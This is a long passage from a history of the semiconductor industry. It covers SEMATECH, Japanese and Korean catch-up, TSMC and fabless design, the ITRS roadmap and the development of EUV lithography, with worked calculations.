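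Members paid more for SEMATECH after the subsidy stopped, which is better evidence that they valued it. Their half of the budget had been about $90 million a year in 1995 and 1996. In 1997 the consortium spent $160 million without public money. Roughly $24 million of that was for a separate project that included European, Korean and Taiwanese firms, but the rest was still more than the members had paid before.

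### Why US chipmakers recovered

In 1989 a commission at MIT called the US chip industry "too fragmented" to meet Japanese competition, in a passage quoted by Langlois and Steinmueller (1999), who reject that diagnosis. Within a few years US firms were ahead again. Ham and colleagues list the 1995 sales of the leading chipmakers and the proportion of each region's total that they represent. Dividing one by the other gives approximate world shares, which can be set beside Sigurdson's for 1989:

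| | 1989 | 1995 |
|---|---|---|
| US firms | 37% | 42% |
| Japanese firms | 53% | 36% |
| All others | 10% | 22% |
| *of which Korean and Taiwanese firms* | – | 15% |

The figures for the two years come from different sources and may not cover the same products, but the changes between them are large. Japanese firms lost about 17 percentage points, of which US firms gained only about 5. Korean and Taiwanese firms gained most of the rest. Korean competition in memory therefore explains much of Japan's decline but little of the US gain.

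The microprocessor is the strongest explanation for the gain itself. Intel's total revenue was about $3 billion in 1989. By 1995 it was the world's largest chipmaker, with chip sales of $13.6 billion, or about 9 percent of the world total. A processor that ran the standard software for personal computers had few substitutes, so Intel did not face the price competition that had driven it out of DRAM. US fabless firms, supplied by Taiwanese foundries, also gained ground in the 1990s.

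The exchange rate is a weaker explanation. The dollar lost almost half its value against the yen between 1985 and 1988, which made US chips cheaper abroad, yet Japan's market share was still rising in 1989. Part of that rise was an accounting effect, because a stronger yen increases the dollar value of sales in Japan. The yen was even stronger in 1995, so this effect cannot explain Japan's decline by then. A weaker dollar may have helped US firms survive the late 1980s, but it does not explain why Intel grew so much faster than its US competitors.

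The timing also counts against crediting SEMATECH with the recovery of US chip firms. The consortium moved into its Austin site in March 1988, and the firms' profits began to recover that year, before its research could have reached their fabs. Irwin and Klenow think that the dollar, the trade agreement and the declining importance of memory may account for most of the recovery. SEMATECH more plausibly helped suppliers. Executives of member firms told the General Accounting Office, which audits federal spending, that they had begun to buy more US equipment because of the consortium. But it did not restore US leadership in steppers, where Nikon and Canon began to lose ground to the Dutch company ASML in the 1990s.

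### How Japan and Korea caught up

Japanese firms, and then Korean firms, went from lagging in memory chips to being among the leaders within twenty years. Korean firms rose faster. Samsung licensed the design of a 64-kilobit DRAM from the US firm Micron in 1983, when Japanese companies were already selling such chips in volume. In 1995 Samsung sold $8.2 billion of chips, nearly as much as Toshiba or Hitachi.

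Japan and South Korea could both buy the best tools. By one estimate that Sakakibara cites, between a quarter and a third of the VLSI project's money, or roughly $70 million to $95 million, went to US equipment makers. Japan's chipmakers could therefore become good before its toolmakers did. Samsung bought from both US and Japanese suppliers. Such purchases also brought knowledge, because a supplier's engineers install the machine and help to make it work.

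Licences gave companies a working design and saved them years of research. NEC, for example, had licensed Fairchild's planar process in the 1960s, long before it joined the VLSI project. Licensees still needed practice in production to make the chips at a good yield.

Japanese and later Korean firms also relied on sales abroad. A DRAM fab is profitable only at high volume, and US computer makers bought enough memory to fill fabs in both countries. When the US government objected, it imposed price floors and tariffs but did not restrict the sale of chipmaking tools. Sigurdson adds that large buyers turned to Korean and Taiwanese suppliers because Japanese firms had become so dominant, which gave the newcomers customers who wanted them to succeed.

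Money and organisation mattered as well, but Japan's later experience suggests that they were not enough. In 1996 Japanese chipmakers and the government started another round of consortia, partly modelled on the VLSI project. The first phase of one of them, ASET, led to 246 patent applications, but Fujimura reports that industry took little interest in the results. Equipment makers did not directly help run the research, although most of it concerned their machines. The technology had also changed, so a better machine from one laboratory could no longer advance the whole industry. Copper wiring, for instance, required the maker of the polishing machine, the supplier of the insulating material and the chipmaker to adjust their work to each other, because the copper and the softer insulator around it had to wear down at the same rate.

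## 1980 to 2016: specialist firms and a shared industry roadmap

### Separating design from manufacturing

In the mid-1970s, engineers outside chip companies could hardly get a chip made. Each manufacturing process had its own layout rules for how wide the lines on a chip had to be and how far apart, and these rules often ran to 40 pages. Lynn Conway, a computer designer at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, compared the situation to a world in which only writers employed by a printing plant could publish. In *Reminiscences of the VLSI Revolution*, Conway (2012) describes how she and Carver Mead of the California Institute of Technology simplified the rules.

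In 1977, Conway proposed stating the design rules as ratios instead of lengths. She took the largest of the minimum widths, gaps and overlaps that a process required, and called half that length λ. Metal lines had to be at least 3λ wide, for example, and lines in the two layers below at least 2λ. The whole set of rules filled two pages. When a fab moved to a finer process, λ shrank and designers could reuse the same drawing. Their layouts took up more silicon than hand-tuned ones, but Conway saw little point in tuning while density doubled every two years. At that rate, density gains offset a layout 20 percent larger than necessary in about six months (2 × log₂ 1.2 = 0.53 years), so tuning is worthwhile only if it takes less time than that.

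Mead and Conway spread the method through a textbook that several universities taught from while it was still a draft. The simpler rules also made it easier to write software that drew and checked layouts. Until then, designers had cut mask patterns by hand from sheets of red film, according to Hutcheson's *Semiconductor History being made in the 1980's* (2017). Shape of Code's *Moore's law was a socially constructed project* argues that doubling the transistors on a chip by manual methods took twice as many engineers, and that without design automation the law would have stalled in the early 1980s at around 150,000 transistors. The exact figure is a guess, but manual design was a real constraint. Intel's 80386 processor already had 275,000 transistors in 1985.

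### TSMC and the first fabless firms

Chip designers could now start companies without a factory, or fab, and two-thirds of the US chip firms founded between 1978 and 1987 had none (Khan 2017, *Scaling Moore's Wall*). They bought spare capacity from integrated manufacturers, especially in Japan. This was risky, according to Hutcheson, because manufacturers dropped outside customers as soon as demand for their own chips picked up, and some copied their customers' designs and sold the chips themselves. But start-ups could no longer build their own fabs instead. A fab had cost less than $10 million in the 1970s, but a leading-edge one cost about $100 million by 1987, more than venture capitalists would provide.

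In 1985, Taiwan's government recruited Morris Chang, who had managed Texas Instruments' chip business, to run its industrial research institute, ITRI. Within weeks a minister, K. T. Li, gave him a few days to produce a plan for a Taiwanese chip company. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral history of Morris Chang* (2007), he recalls concluding that Taiwan had almost no strength in research, circuit design, marketing or intellectual property, and only a potential strength in manufacturing. A company that made other firms' chips and sold none of its own, which Chang called the "least evil choice", would need only that strength.

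Even in manufacturing, ITRI was behind. It had licensed a process from the US firm RCA in 1975, when the process was about a generation old, and by 1987 ITRI was two and a half generations behind the leaders. Most of the industry also thought a pure foundry had no market, because established chipmakers would send it only their overflow or products that were losing money. Chang had seen many designers at US companies who wanted to leave but could not raise the money for a fab, and he hoped a foundry would let them leave. He says he could not foresee the rise of fabless firms and "only hoped for it".

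TSMC opened in 1987 with the Dutch electronics company Philips as its only large corporate investor, holding 28 percent. It lost money in 1987 and again in 1990, and relied mainly on leftover orders from big companies. Existing fabless firms preferred Japanese manufacturers, which had better technology and which they trusted more. From 1991 the number of fabless firms rose quickly, from fewer than 100 to about 1,000 by 2007, Chang estimated. By then their combined revenue had reached about $50 billion, according to the Computer History Museum's *An Evening with Morris Chang* (2007).

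### What each side gained

A rough calculation shows why the arrangement suited designers. Suppose a fab costs $100 million, lasts five years, and can process 120,000 wafers a year, which was TSMC's early capacity according to Cadence. The building and machines then cost $20 million a year. A start-up that owns the fab and needs only 6,000 wafers a year pays about $3,300 per wafer, before materials and labor. If 20 such firms share the fab, each pays about $170 per wafer.

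The foundry gained steadier demand. Kyu, in *Semiconductor Technology Roadmaps*, points out that a foundry with customers in many markets can keep its lines busy even when some of their products fail, while an integrated manufacturer bears the risk of both the fab and the product. If each of N equal customers has orders that vary by a percentage s from year to year, and ρ is the correlation between any two customers' orders, then

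variation in the foundry's total orders = s × √(ρ + (1 − ρ) ÷ N)

If 20 customers' orders each vary by 30 percent and are independent, the total varies by only 7 percent. But chip sales tend to rise and fall together, and with a correlation of 0.3 between orders, the total varies by 17 percent.

Sharing a fab therefore favours large foundries, and TSMC made most of the profits. Chang cites an analyst's calculation from about 2005 that TSMC had earned 110 percent of all the profit ever made by pure foundries, so its competitors had together lost money. Kyu estimates that TSMC took about ten years to catch up technically with the leading integrated manufacturers.

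Intel and the large memory makers kept design and manufacturing together, because each new product depended on fitting the circuit design and the manufacturing process to each other. The separation of design from manufacturing at other firms also left less money for long-term research. Khan reports that most of the new fabless firms did no basic research, while the large companies that had done it were cutting back. General Electric bought RCA in 1986 and gave up RCA's laboratory, and Texas Instruments closed its central research organisation in the mid-1990s.

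### Many suppliers and one deadline

Specialisation made each firm better at its own step, but a new node is useful only when every step is ready. A finer lithography tool needs a resist that can record the finer image, masks accurate enough to project it, etching machines that can cut it into the film, and measuring instruments that can find its defects. If a node depends on ten such products, and each independently has a 90 percent chance of being ready on time, there is only about a 35 percent chance that all ten will be. A resist maker that invests early may also wait years for its first sales if the lithography tool is late.

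Suppliers had solved a simpler version of this problem in the early 1970s. Chipmakers were ordering silicon wafers to more than 2,000 specifications, which wasted scarce silicon, so equipment and materials firms agreed on a standard wafer through their new trade association, SEMI (Semiconductor Engineering's *50 Years Of Moore's Law*). Nodes were harder to coordinate because each one needed dozens of new inventions by a particular year, while firms had to agree on a standard wafer only once.

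For much of the 1980s, the industry relied on shared expectations. Flamm suggests that memory makers kept to a three-year timetable because each expected its competitors to do the same, even though they might have earned more if all of them had moved more slowly. Suppliers could therefore predict roughly when chipmakers would want new machines, but not what each machine would have to do.

### The national and international roadmaps

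SEMATECH made the first attempts at a fuller plan, holding about 30 workshops on separate technologies in 1987 and 1988. In April 1991, a government advisory committee then brought together nearly 100 people to plan a 0.12-micrometre process for the year 2000, about one generation ahead of existing forecasts. According to Spencer and Seidel, many in the industry thought this was possible but doubted it was worth the money.

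The Semiconductor Industry Association, the trade body of US chipmakers, took over the work and put Gordon Moore in charge. In November 1992 about 200 people from industry, universities and government met for three days in Irving, Texas. They split into 11 working groups, on subjects such as lithography, wiring and packaging, and revised drafts the groups had circulated beforehand. The resulting roadmap covered five generations, from 0.5 micrometres in 1992 to 0.10 in 2007. It also gave each step a budget. The target cost of processing a square centimetre of wafer was $4.00 in 1992, falling to $3.50 by 2007, and lithography's share was 35 percent, or $1.40 at the start. A toolmaker could see what its machine had to do, in which year, and roughly how much chipmakers could afford to spend on using it.

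The roadmap's second edition, in 1994, assumed that chips would keep quadrupling in complexity every three years. Many experts doubted this, but nobody could agree on how to model a slowdown. The roadmap cost about $1 million a year to produce and was free to anyone. US agencies used it to set research priorities, and SEMATECH reorganised its programmes around it. In 1998 the Americans invited Europe, Japan, Korea and Taiwan to take part, and the national roadmap became the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS). Khan reports that the first joint revision changed more than half of the previous year's figures. A full edition then appeared every two years, with updated tables in between.

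Each edition centred on tables with a row for each requirement and a column for each year. The 2001 chapter on wafers and transistors, which the Semiconductor Industry Association (2018) has put online, explains where the numbers came from. Large flaws in the silicon layer grown on a wafer ruin any processor they fall on, so the simple yield model, e^(−A×D), applies. The working group wanted to lose no more than 1 percent of processors with an area (A) of 3.1 cm² to these flaws. The density of flaws (D) therefore had to stay below −ln(0.99) ÷ 3.1, or about 0.003 per square centimetre, which is the limit in the table.

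Colours showed how close the industry was to meeting each requirement. White meant that engineers had a manufacturable solution and were refining it, yellow meant that they knew of one, and red meant that they knew of none. People called a column full of red boxes the "red brick wall". Kahng (2002) also defined a red brick as something that requires billions of dollars of research. The executive summary of the ITRS (2001) argued that no single company could easily pay for all the research needed, and that firms should share much of it before they began to compete.

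Kyu notes that the roadmap had no budget, made no organisation responsible for a target and avoided recommending one solution over another. It suggested only a general division of labour, in which companies would pay for the next two generations, share the cost of research on the two after that, and leave the most distant one mainly to universities and public laboratories.

### How one row became a machine

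One of the most difficult rows concerned the insulator between a transistor's gate and the silicon below it. Following Dennard's scaling rules, chipmakers had thinned this layer of silicon dioxide with each generation. Below about 1.5 nm, electrons pass straight through by quantum tunnelling, and the leakage grows exponentially as the layer gets thinner. Suehle, Vogel and colleagues reported that 1.6 nm might still be tolerable in high-performance chips. Semiconductor Digest gives the requirements from two editions:

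| Year of production | 1999 edition | 2001 edition |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 1.5–1.9 nm | 1.2–1.5 nm |
| 2005 | 1.0–1.5 nm | 0.8–1.3 nm (red) |
| 2007 | – | 0.6–1.1 nm (red) |
| 2008 | 0.8–1.2 nm | – |

The figures are for "equivalent" thickness, so a physically thicker layer of another material could meet them. The gate's control depends on the insulator's dielectric constant, k, divided by its thickness. An insulator with five times the k of silicon dioxide can be five times as thick and give the gate the same control, and far fewer electrons tunnel through the thicker layer. To meet the figures this way, the industry needed suppliers to provide a "high-k" material and a machine that could deposit it evenly, a few atoms deep, over a whole wafer.

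The 1998 roadmap had listed tunnelling as a problem without a known solution. In 1999 the Dutch toolmaker ASM International bought Microchemistry, a company with more than ten years' experience building films one atomic layer at a time. A year later it shipped a machine for making gates at 100 nm and below, according to ASM (2001). The consortium, now called International SEMATECH, made the "future gate stack" one of its six priorities for carrying out the roadmap. Intel bought 4 percent of ASM's shares and noted in its announcement that ASM's technology met key requirements of the ITRS. ASM later reported that its high-k machine was in production at the 45-nm node.

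That was one node later than the 2001 edition had called for. Chipmakers produced the 65-nm node without the new insulator, partly by straining the silicon so that charge moved through it faster. So a red box did not always mark a problem that would stop progress. It is also hard to say how much the roadmap influenced ASM, because Microchemistry had worked on atomic layers long before the row turned red, and large customers could have told ASM about the problem directly. The roadmap's more distinctive contribution was to give the same dates to everyone else whose products had to work with the new insulator. The investment paid off. ASM (2026) reported record revenue of €3.2 billion for 2025, driven mainly by chipmakers' spending on the 2-nm node, where atomic-layer deposition has found new uses.

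Forecasts for other rows moved back and forth. The 2001 edition set a 2013 target of 0.0041 square micrometres for the area of a memory cell, in a red box because nobody knew how to reach it. Kyu's comparison of later editions shows the 2013 target loosening to 0.0061, tightening to 0.0031 in the 2011 edition, and ending at 0.0047. The 2001 figure was within about 15 percent of the last one.

### From three years to two

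The roadmap was much less accurate about timing. Chipmakers had introduced a new node about every three years for decades, and the 1994 edition assumed that they would continue to do so. Flamm's dates show how quickly they got ahead of it:

| Node | Year in the 1994 roadmap | Actual year |
|---|---|---|
| 250 nm | 1998 | 1997 |
| 180 nm | 2001 | 1999 |
| 130 nm | 2004 | 2001 |

By 2001 the industry was three years ahead of its plan and within about a year of the 0.12-micrometre goal that had seemed too expensive in 1991. Processor gates shrank even faster. Semiconductor Digest's *Future IC fabrication rests on solutions to circuit and device scaling issues* reports that the 1999 edition of the roadmap projected a gate length of 65 nm for 2005, and the 2001 edition cut that projection to 32 nm.

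There are three main explanations for the faster pace. The first is coordination. SEMATECH's long-range plan of 1992 aimed to shorten the time between generations, and Flamm suggests that when a large group of chipmakers announces specific targets, suppliers have reason to expect a faster pace and invest accordingly. The second is competition. Korean and Taiwanese firms were pressing US chipmakers, and Khan argues that the race to sell the fastest microprocessor, which Intel led, pushed firms ahead of the roadmap. The third is that lithography improved faster than planners had expected. In 1987 they were considering X-rays for 0.35-micrometre features, but by 1994 the industry had decided that ordinary ultraviolet light, with a wavelength of 365 nm, would do. The next tools used a wavelength of 248 nm, about a third shorter.

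The order of events favours competition as the explanation for the faster pace. The 250-nm node arrived early, while the published roadmap still showed three-year intervals, and a two-year interval for the next step did not appear until the 1997 edition. The 1999 edition returned to three years, but chipmakers ignored it and kept moving faster. Better lithography made this possible, but one change of wavelength provides only about one node's worth of shrinkage, so it cannot explain three early nodes in a row. Coordination probably had more effect on whether suppliers could keep up than on how fast chipmakers wanted to go. Flamm doubts that anyone can separate the effects completely.

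A 1984 law made the roadmap legally easier by partly exempting US research consortia from antitrust rules. Flamm warned that competitors who jointly set the pace of progress could also collude to slow it down. The fate of the 1999 edition suggests that they could not have enforced such an agreement at the time.

Prices fell faster as well, and Flamm calculated how much of this the shorter cycle could explain. With four times the components on 1.4 times the silicon, each generation of memory chips cuts the cost of a component to 1.4 ÷ 4 = 0.35 of what it was. The yearly fall then depends on the length of the cycle:

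- with a three-year cycle, 1 − 0.35^(1/3) = 30 percent a year
- with a two-year cycle, 1 − 0.35^(1/2) = 41 percent a year

Actual prices, adjusted for quality, fell by more than that:

| | Before the end of 1995 | After the end of 1995 |
|---|---|---|
| Memory chips (DRAM) | 12% a year (from 1991) | 64% a year (to 1998) |
| Intel microprocessors | 47% a year (from 1993) | 62% a year (to 1999) |

Flamm concluded that much of the acceleration was temporary, and named weak demand, fiercer competition and shorter product lives among the likely causes. Memory prices fell by an average of about 38 percent a year from 1991 to 1998, close to what the shorter cycle implies, so the collapse after 1995 was partly a correction of unusually high prices before it. Before the cycle changed, microprocessor prices were already falling faster than a two-year cycle would predict. The shorter cycle probably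 added about 10 percentage points to the long-run fall in the cost of a component, far less than one might first infer from the price figures.

### Why the ITRS ended

The roadmap worked best while progress meant making the same transistor smaller. Kyu explains that Dennard's scaling rules let planners calculate most requirements from one number, the size of the smallest feature. The rules stopped working in the mid-2000s, and some of the roadmap's forecasts proved wrong. According to Khan, the 2003 edition forecast that processors would go from 3 GHz to 53 GHz by 2018. Heat kept them at a few gigahertz, so designers put several processor cores on a chip instead.

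Chipmakers now had more than one way to improve their products, using new materials and new transistor shapes. Their customers' needs had also diverged. Memory had once set the pace for the whole industry, but by 2005 the ITRS had a second category, "More than Moore", for radio circuits, sensors and other parts that gain little from shrinking. Fabless companies and the makers of phones and data centres increasingly decided what chips should do, and a roadmap that started from the transistor was less useful to them.

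The number of firms that needed a common plan had also fallen, because each generation of fabs cost more and fewer companies could afford to build one. A public table of requirements is valuable when a dozen chipmakers are buying similar machines. When only a few are left, a toolmaker can ask each one directly what it needs, and a detailed forecast of the next node comes close to revealing one firm's plans.

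The last edition of the ITRS, dated 2015, came out in 2016. The engineering society IEEE sponsors its successor, the International Roadmap for Devices and Systems (IRDS), which starts from what computer systems need. In the first IRDS, in 2017, the red wall for memory cells was only four years away, compared with 12 in 2001. It is still unclear whether the ITRS sped up the industry as a whole. Kyu found that its effect on progress was hard to demonstrate, and noted that Japanese chipmakers had the same information as everyone else but still lost market share for decades.

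Pairs of companies now do most of the detailed planning for the leading edge. TSMC gives its largest customers early versions of its design rules while a process is still in development, so they can start designing chips and ask for changes. It also tells toolmakers what a future node will need and tests their machines before they are ready for sale. Intel's purchase of shares in ASML was an earlier example of such direct ties.

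Some joint research continues at imec, a centre in Leuven, Belgium, that the Flemish government helped to found in 1984. Chipmakers, toolmakers and materials suppliers pay to join its programmes, send engineers to work there and share the results. Suppliers can test a new machine in imec's clean rooms with the resists, masks and etching steps it will be used with. Imec also publishes its own logic roadmap. Anyone could read in the ITRS, free of charge, what the next node would require and which problems were unsolved. A company that wants to reach the leading edge today can still learn the general direction from public roadmaps, but the specifications that suppliers build to are mostly confidential.

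## 1985 to 2019: how extreme ultraviolet lithography was developed

*Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography* (VerWey, 2024) reports that the industry's roadmap in the mid-1990s called for a new kind of lithography in volume production by 2005. Volume production began in 2019. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography uses light with a wavelength of 13.5 nm, about a fourteenth that of the deep ultraviolet (DUV) light that fabs had used until then. Physicists proposed it in the 1980s, and for most of the next thirty years many people in the industry doubted that it would ever work in a factory.

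### The resolution formula

Three quantities determine the smallest feature that a lithography tool can print in one exposure:

smallest feature = k₁ × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

A wider cone of light means a larger aperture, and k₁ covers the rest of the process, including the resist, the mask and the angle of the lighting. For two separate points of light, k₁ is 0.61. Chipmakers can go lower because they adjust the mask and the lighting to the pattern they want. Fomenkov (2019), in *EUV Source for Lithography in HVM*, a talk by one of ASML's engineers, gives 0.3 to 0.4 as typical and 0.25 as the theoretical limit. The formula then gives these results:

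| | Wavelength | Numerical aperture | Limit (k₁ = 0.25) | In practice (k₁ = 0.32) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DUV in air | 193 nm | 0.93 | 52 nm | 66 nm |
| Immersion DUV | 193 nm | 1.35 | 36 nm | 46 nm |
| EUV | 13.5 nm | 0.33 | 10 nm | 13 nm |
| High-aperture EUV | 13.5 nm | 0.55 | 6 nm | 8 nm |

The last column matches the 13 nm and 8 nm that ASML quotes for its two types of EUV machine. ASML first delivered the 8 nm type at the end of 2023. Chipmakers have come closer to the limit with immersion tools, which they use to print lines about 40 nm wide.

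A larger aperture gives finer features without a new wavelength, but it makes focusing harder. The depth of focus, the range of heights over which the image stays sharp, is proportional to the wavelength divided by the square of the aperture. Raising the aperture from 0.33 to 0.55 makes features 1.7 times finer but reduces the depth of focus to 36 percent of what it was, so the wafer has to be flatter and the resist thinner. The aperture also cannot exceed 1 in air.

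### Immersion and multipatterning

Around 2000, the obvious next step after 193 nm light was 157 nm light. Ordinary lens glass absorbs it, so Nikon tried lenses of calcium fluoride, a brittle crystal that tends to crack when heated. *The world's most complex machine* (Works in Progress, 2026) reports that Burn Lin, a researcher at TSMC, advised ASML to keep using 193 nm light and put a layer of water between the lens and the wafer. Water shortens the light's wavelength by a factor of about 1.44, from 193 nm to 134 nm, so this method achieved a wavelength below 157 nm without an exotic crystal.

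Nikon gave up on 157 nm in 2005. By then ASML had 53 percent of the lithography market and could charge about $55 million for a machine, while Nikon got $30 million for a comparable one. ASML's machines also had two wafer tables, so they could measure one wafer while exposing another.

Multipatterning let chipmakers make still finer patterns with DUV. The resolution formula gives a minimum spacing for lines printed in a single exposure, but a fab can print every second line, etch it, coat the wafer again and print the missing lines in the gaps. In a common variant, the fab deposits a film on both sides of each printed line and then removes the line, which leaves two thinner ones. Doing this once turns a 40 nm pattern into a 20 nm one, and doing it twice gives 10 nm. Chipmakers used these methods down to the 7-nm node.

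The drawback is that DUV takes more steps. VerWey reports an ASML estimate that a 7-nm chip needs 34 lithography steps with DUV but only nine with EUV. ASML has an interest in the comparison, but extra steps do lower yield. If each step ruined one chip in 200, 84 percent of chips would survive 34 steps and 96 percent would survive nine. Each additional exposure also has to line up with the earlier ones to within a few nanometres, and it takes up time on coating, etching and cleaning machines as well as on the lithography tool.

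Immersion lithography and multipatterning kept transistor density rising while EUV was delayed, and made EUV less urgent. In 2005 a conference keynote speaker predicted that "no one will ever print a wafer for profit with EUV".

### Inside an EUV machine

Glass and air both absorb light of 13.5 nm. An EUV machine therefore uses mirrors in place of lenses and keeps the light in a vacuum, or in gas at very low pressure. It prints a wafer in six steps:

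1. A generator melts tin and forces it through a nozzle. Vibrations break up the jet, and the small drops merge in flight into droplets about 30 micrometres across. Each second, 50,000 of them cross the chamber at around 80 metres per second.
2. A weak laser pulse hits each droplet and spreads it into a target about 400 micrometres wide.
3. A much stronger pulse, from a carbon dioxide laser of more than 20 kilowatts, turns the target into plasma. According to Bits&Chips' *Tracing the path of light through an EUV scanner*, the tin atoms lose up to 13 electrons each. The plasma gives off light over a range of wavelengths that includes 13.5 nm.
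4. A large curved mirror, the collector, gathers the light and focuses it through a small opening into the scanner, the part of the machine that prints the wafer.
5. Further mirrors shape the beam and direct it onto the mask. The mask is also a mirror, with the circuit pattern on it in a material that absorbs the light.
6. A last set of mirrors shrinks the image to a quarter of its size and projects it onto the resist. The mask and the wafer move together so that the beam sweeps across the pattern.

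The mirrors consist of many alternating layers of molybdenum and silicon, with each pair about 7 nm thick. A single boundary between layers reflects very little, but at this spacing the reflections from all the boundaries reinforce each other. The layers reflect well only in a narrow band of wavelengths around 13.5 nm, so the light source has to match them. The surfaces must also be so smooth that if a mirror were the size of Germany, its bumps would be only millimetres high.

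Tin from the plasma would soon coat the collector mirror, so engineers fill the source chamber with low-pressure hydrogen. The hydrogen slows the flying tin and reacts with tin that has already settled on the mirror, forming a gas, SnH₄, that pumps can remove. The hydrogen also absorbs some of the light, and designers accept a loss of up to 20 or 30 percent.

### From 10 watts to 250

Most of the light never reaches the wafer. If each of ten mirrors reflects 70 percent, only 2.8 percent remains (0.70¹⁰). Fomenkov, Brandt and colleagues (2017), in *Light sources for high-volume manufacturing EUV lithography*, use a reflectivity of 67 percent and get about 2 percent. Small improvements to the coatings therefore make a large difference. Raising each mirror's reflectivity from 67 to 70 percent delivers 55 percent more light. Including the scanner's other losses, they estimate that a 200-watt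 source is needed to put 0.55 watts on the wafer, or about 0.3 percent of the source's power.

A weak light source made the machine too slow for production. ASML tests its machines with 96 exposures per wafer, each 26 by 33 mm, and a resist that needs 20 millijoules per square centimetre, so exposing one layer takes about 16 joules. If 0.3 percent of the source's light reaches the wafer, a 10-watt source needs about ten minutes to expose it, and a 250-watt source needs 24 seconds.

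ASML set 250 watts as its target because this would allow about 125 wafers an hour. Progress towards it was slow:

| | Source power | Where |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 10 W | Customers' research sites |
| 2013 | 50 W | Development systems |
| 2014 | 40 W, later 80 W and 100 W | First production models |
| 2015–2016 | 210 W for one hour | ASML's laboratories |
| 2017 | 250 W | Announced as reached |
| 2018 | 250 W | Chipmakers' fabs |

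Most of the early gain came from a better use of the laser. Source power is proportional to the laser's power, the share of it that becomes EUV light, and the fraction left after engineers hold some back to keep the pulses even. For 2011 and 2013, Fomenkov and colleagues' figures give:

- 2011: 8,000 W × 0.8% × 0.55 = 35 W
- 2013: 12,000 W × 2.5% × 0.70 = 210 W

Losses at the collector and in the gas then reduced the power to 10 and 50 watts. Of the three factors, the conversion of laser light into EUV light improved most, largely because the weak first pulse spread the droplet into a wide, thin target, which absorbs the main pulse better than a compact droplet. By 2015 conversion had passed 5 percent.

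Outsiders had good reason for doubt. Lammers reports in *EUV Remains Elusive* that in 2012 the 250-watt target for source power was roughly ten times what ASML had, and that an Intel lithography manager thought some layers would need 1,000 watts. *ASML's road to 1000-watt EUV source power* (Van Gerven, 2025) calls the source by far the main reason that EUV missed its intended start around 2010. When the source reached 250 watts, Laser Focus World's *The secret of EUV generation* (2017) credited careful work on "minute details" rather than a single breakthrough.

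### Laboratory work in Japan and the United States

US researchers first intended to use these wavelengths, then known as soft X-rays, in telescopes and microscopes. X-ray mirrors had worked only when the light struck them at a glancing angle. Jim Underwood and Troy Barbee's layered mirrors removed this restriction, and Hiroo Kinoshita of the Japanese telephone company NTT saw that such mirrors could be used to print circuits, according to SPIE's *Hiroo Kinoshita*. In 1986 he presented the first images to an audience that seemed unwilling to believe he had made them.

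Americans with the same idea fared no better. Bell Laboratories proposed it to the US government in 1986, and the reviewers replied that silicon circuits would never need features of 0.1 micrometres. By 2001 chipmakers were selling transistors with gates shorter than that. Andrew Hawryluk of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory wrote a 30-page paper on the idea after a visiting professor asked whether his group's mirrors had any use. He went home from a conference "vowing never to talk about EUV lithography again", he recalls in Hofman (2022), *Making EUV*, a history that ASML published. A week later William Brinkman of Bell Laboratories called him, and then persuaded the Department of Energy to fund the research.

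Livermore's researchers came from its laser fusion programme, so they knew how to make hot plasma and measure its light. By the early 1990s Sandia National Laboratories and Bell Laboratories had demonstrated a complete printing system with a plasma source. In 1992 Intel's chief executive, Andrew Grove, approved $200 million for the company's own work on the technology. The following year researchers changed its name from soft X-ray to extreme ultraviolet lithography. They wanted to make it sound like the next step after deep ultraviolet and to distance it from X-ray proximity lithography, which IBM and NTT were still pursuing despite trouble with its masks.

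### The EUV LLC

Budget cuts in 1996 threatened to end the Department of Energy's programme. Intel paid to keep the teams together, and in 1997 it formed the EUV LLC with the chipmakers AMD and Motorola. In Intel's *Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography Conference Call* (1997), Energy Secretary Federico Peña put the budget at $250 million over three years. About $130 million was for the department's laboratories, and the rest covered the companies' own staff, materials and equipment. Livermore developed mirror coatings, Sandia the light source, and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory ways to measure the optics, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Extreme Ultra Violet Lithography (EUVL) Milestone Celebration Background*.

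It was a bold bet, because in the same year a SEMATECH task force ranked EUV last of four candidates to succeed DUV, behind X-rays, electron beams and ion beams. Gordon Moore said on the call that chipmakers would need the technology in production by about 2002.

The companies that paid for the research did not build lithography tools, so they had to choose a toolmaker. Intel's *Government-Industry Partnership To Develop Advanced Lithography Technology* (1997) listed both ASML and Nikon among the project's supporters. Nikon was the natural partner. It had half of the world market, while US toolmakers together had less than a tenth, according to *Cooperative Research and Development Agreements and Semiconductor Technology* (Schacht and McLoughlin, 1998), a report to Congress. Critics objected that Nikon could use technology from public laboratories to drive its US rivals out of business. Supporters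 answered that private companies were now paying for the work and had a right to choose the best toolmaker they could find.

The critics succeeded in keeping out the Japanese companies, Nikon and Canon. The remaining US candidate, Silicon Valley Group, had about 5 percent of the market, and Intel did not want to depend on it alone. In 1999 the consortium admitted ASML, over objections from some US officials. According to VerWey, ASML promised a US factory comparable to its Dutch one, 55 percent US components in its commercial EUV machines, and access to its European research. Works in Progress reports that ASML promised a research centre rather than a factory, and that nobody enforced the rule on components. By a later count, only about 13 percent of ASML's spending on suppliers goes to the United States.

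In 2001 ASML bought Silicon Valley Group, which made it the world's largest lithography company and left the US without a lithography toolmaker of its own. The EUV LLC built a full-scale prototype, showed that it could print dense patterns, and closed in 2004.

### How ASML ended up alone

Philips and ASM International founded ASML in 1984 as a joint venture. Its first machine, which moved the wafer with oil pressure, leaked and sold badly, and by 1988 Philips was considering closing the company. ASML could not afford to make its own lenses and motors, so it bought them and concentrated on designing and assembling the whole machine. German engineers warned that it would lose control of its product. But machines built from separate modules were quick to repair, which helped persuade IBM to buy ASML's 1991 model even though Nikon's was more precise.

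ASML formed a European research group on EUV in 1998 with the German optics company Zeiss and the British firm Oxford Instruments. In 2001 it assigned a small team to build a prototype, and in 2006 it shipped two prototypes, one to imec and the other to a research centre in Albany, New York. Chipmakers could try the machine at imec before committing any money, and seeing it there led TSMC to work with ASML on EUV, according to Works in Progress.

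Canon worked mainly on X-ray lithography until 2001, and Nikon mainly on electron beams until 2005. Both also had EUV programmes supported by the Japanese government, and Nikon announced in 2007 that it would ship two EUV machines, one of them to Intel. Intel wanted a second supplier and had bought $90 million of Nikon's bonds in 2003, partly to keep Nikon interested in EUV. Canon stopped developing EUV systems in 2009, and Nikon stopped in 2011.

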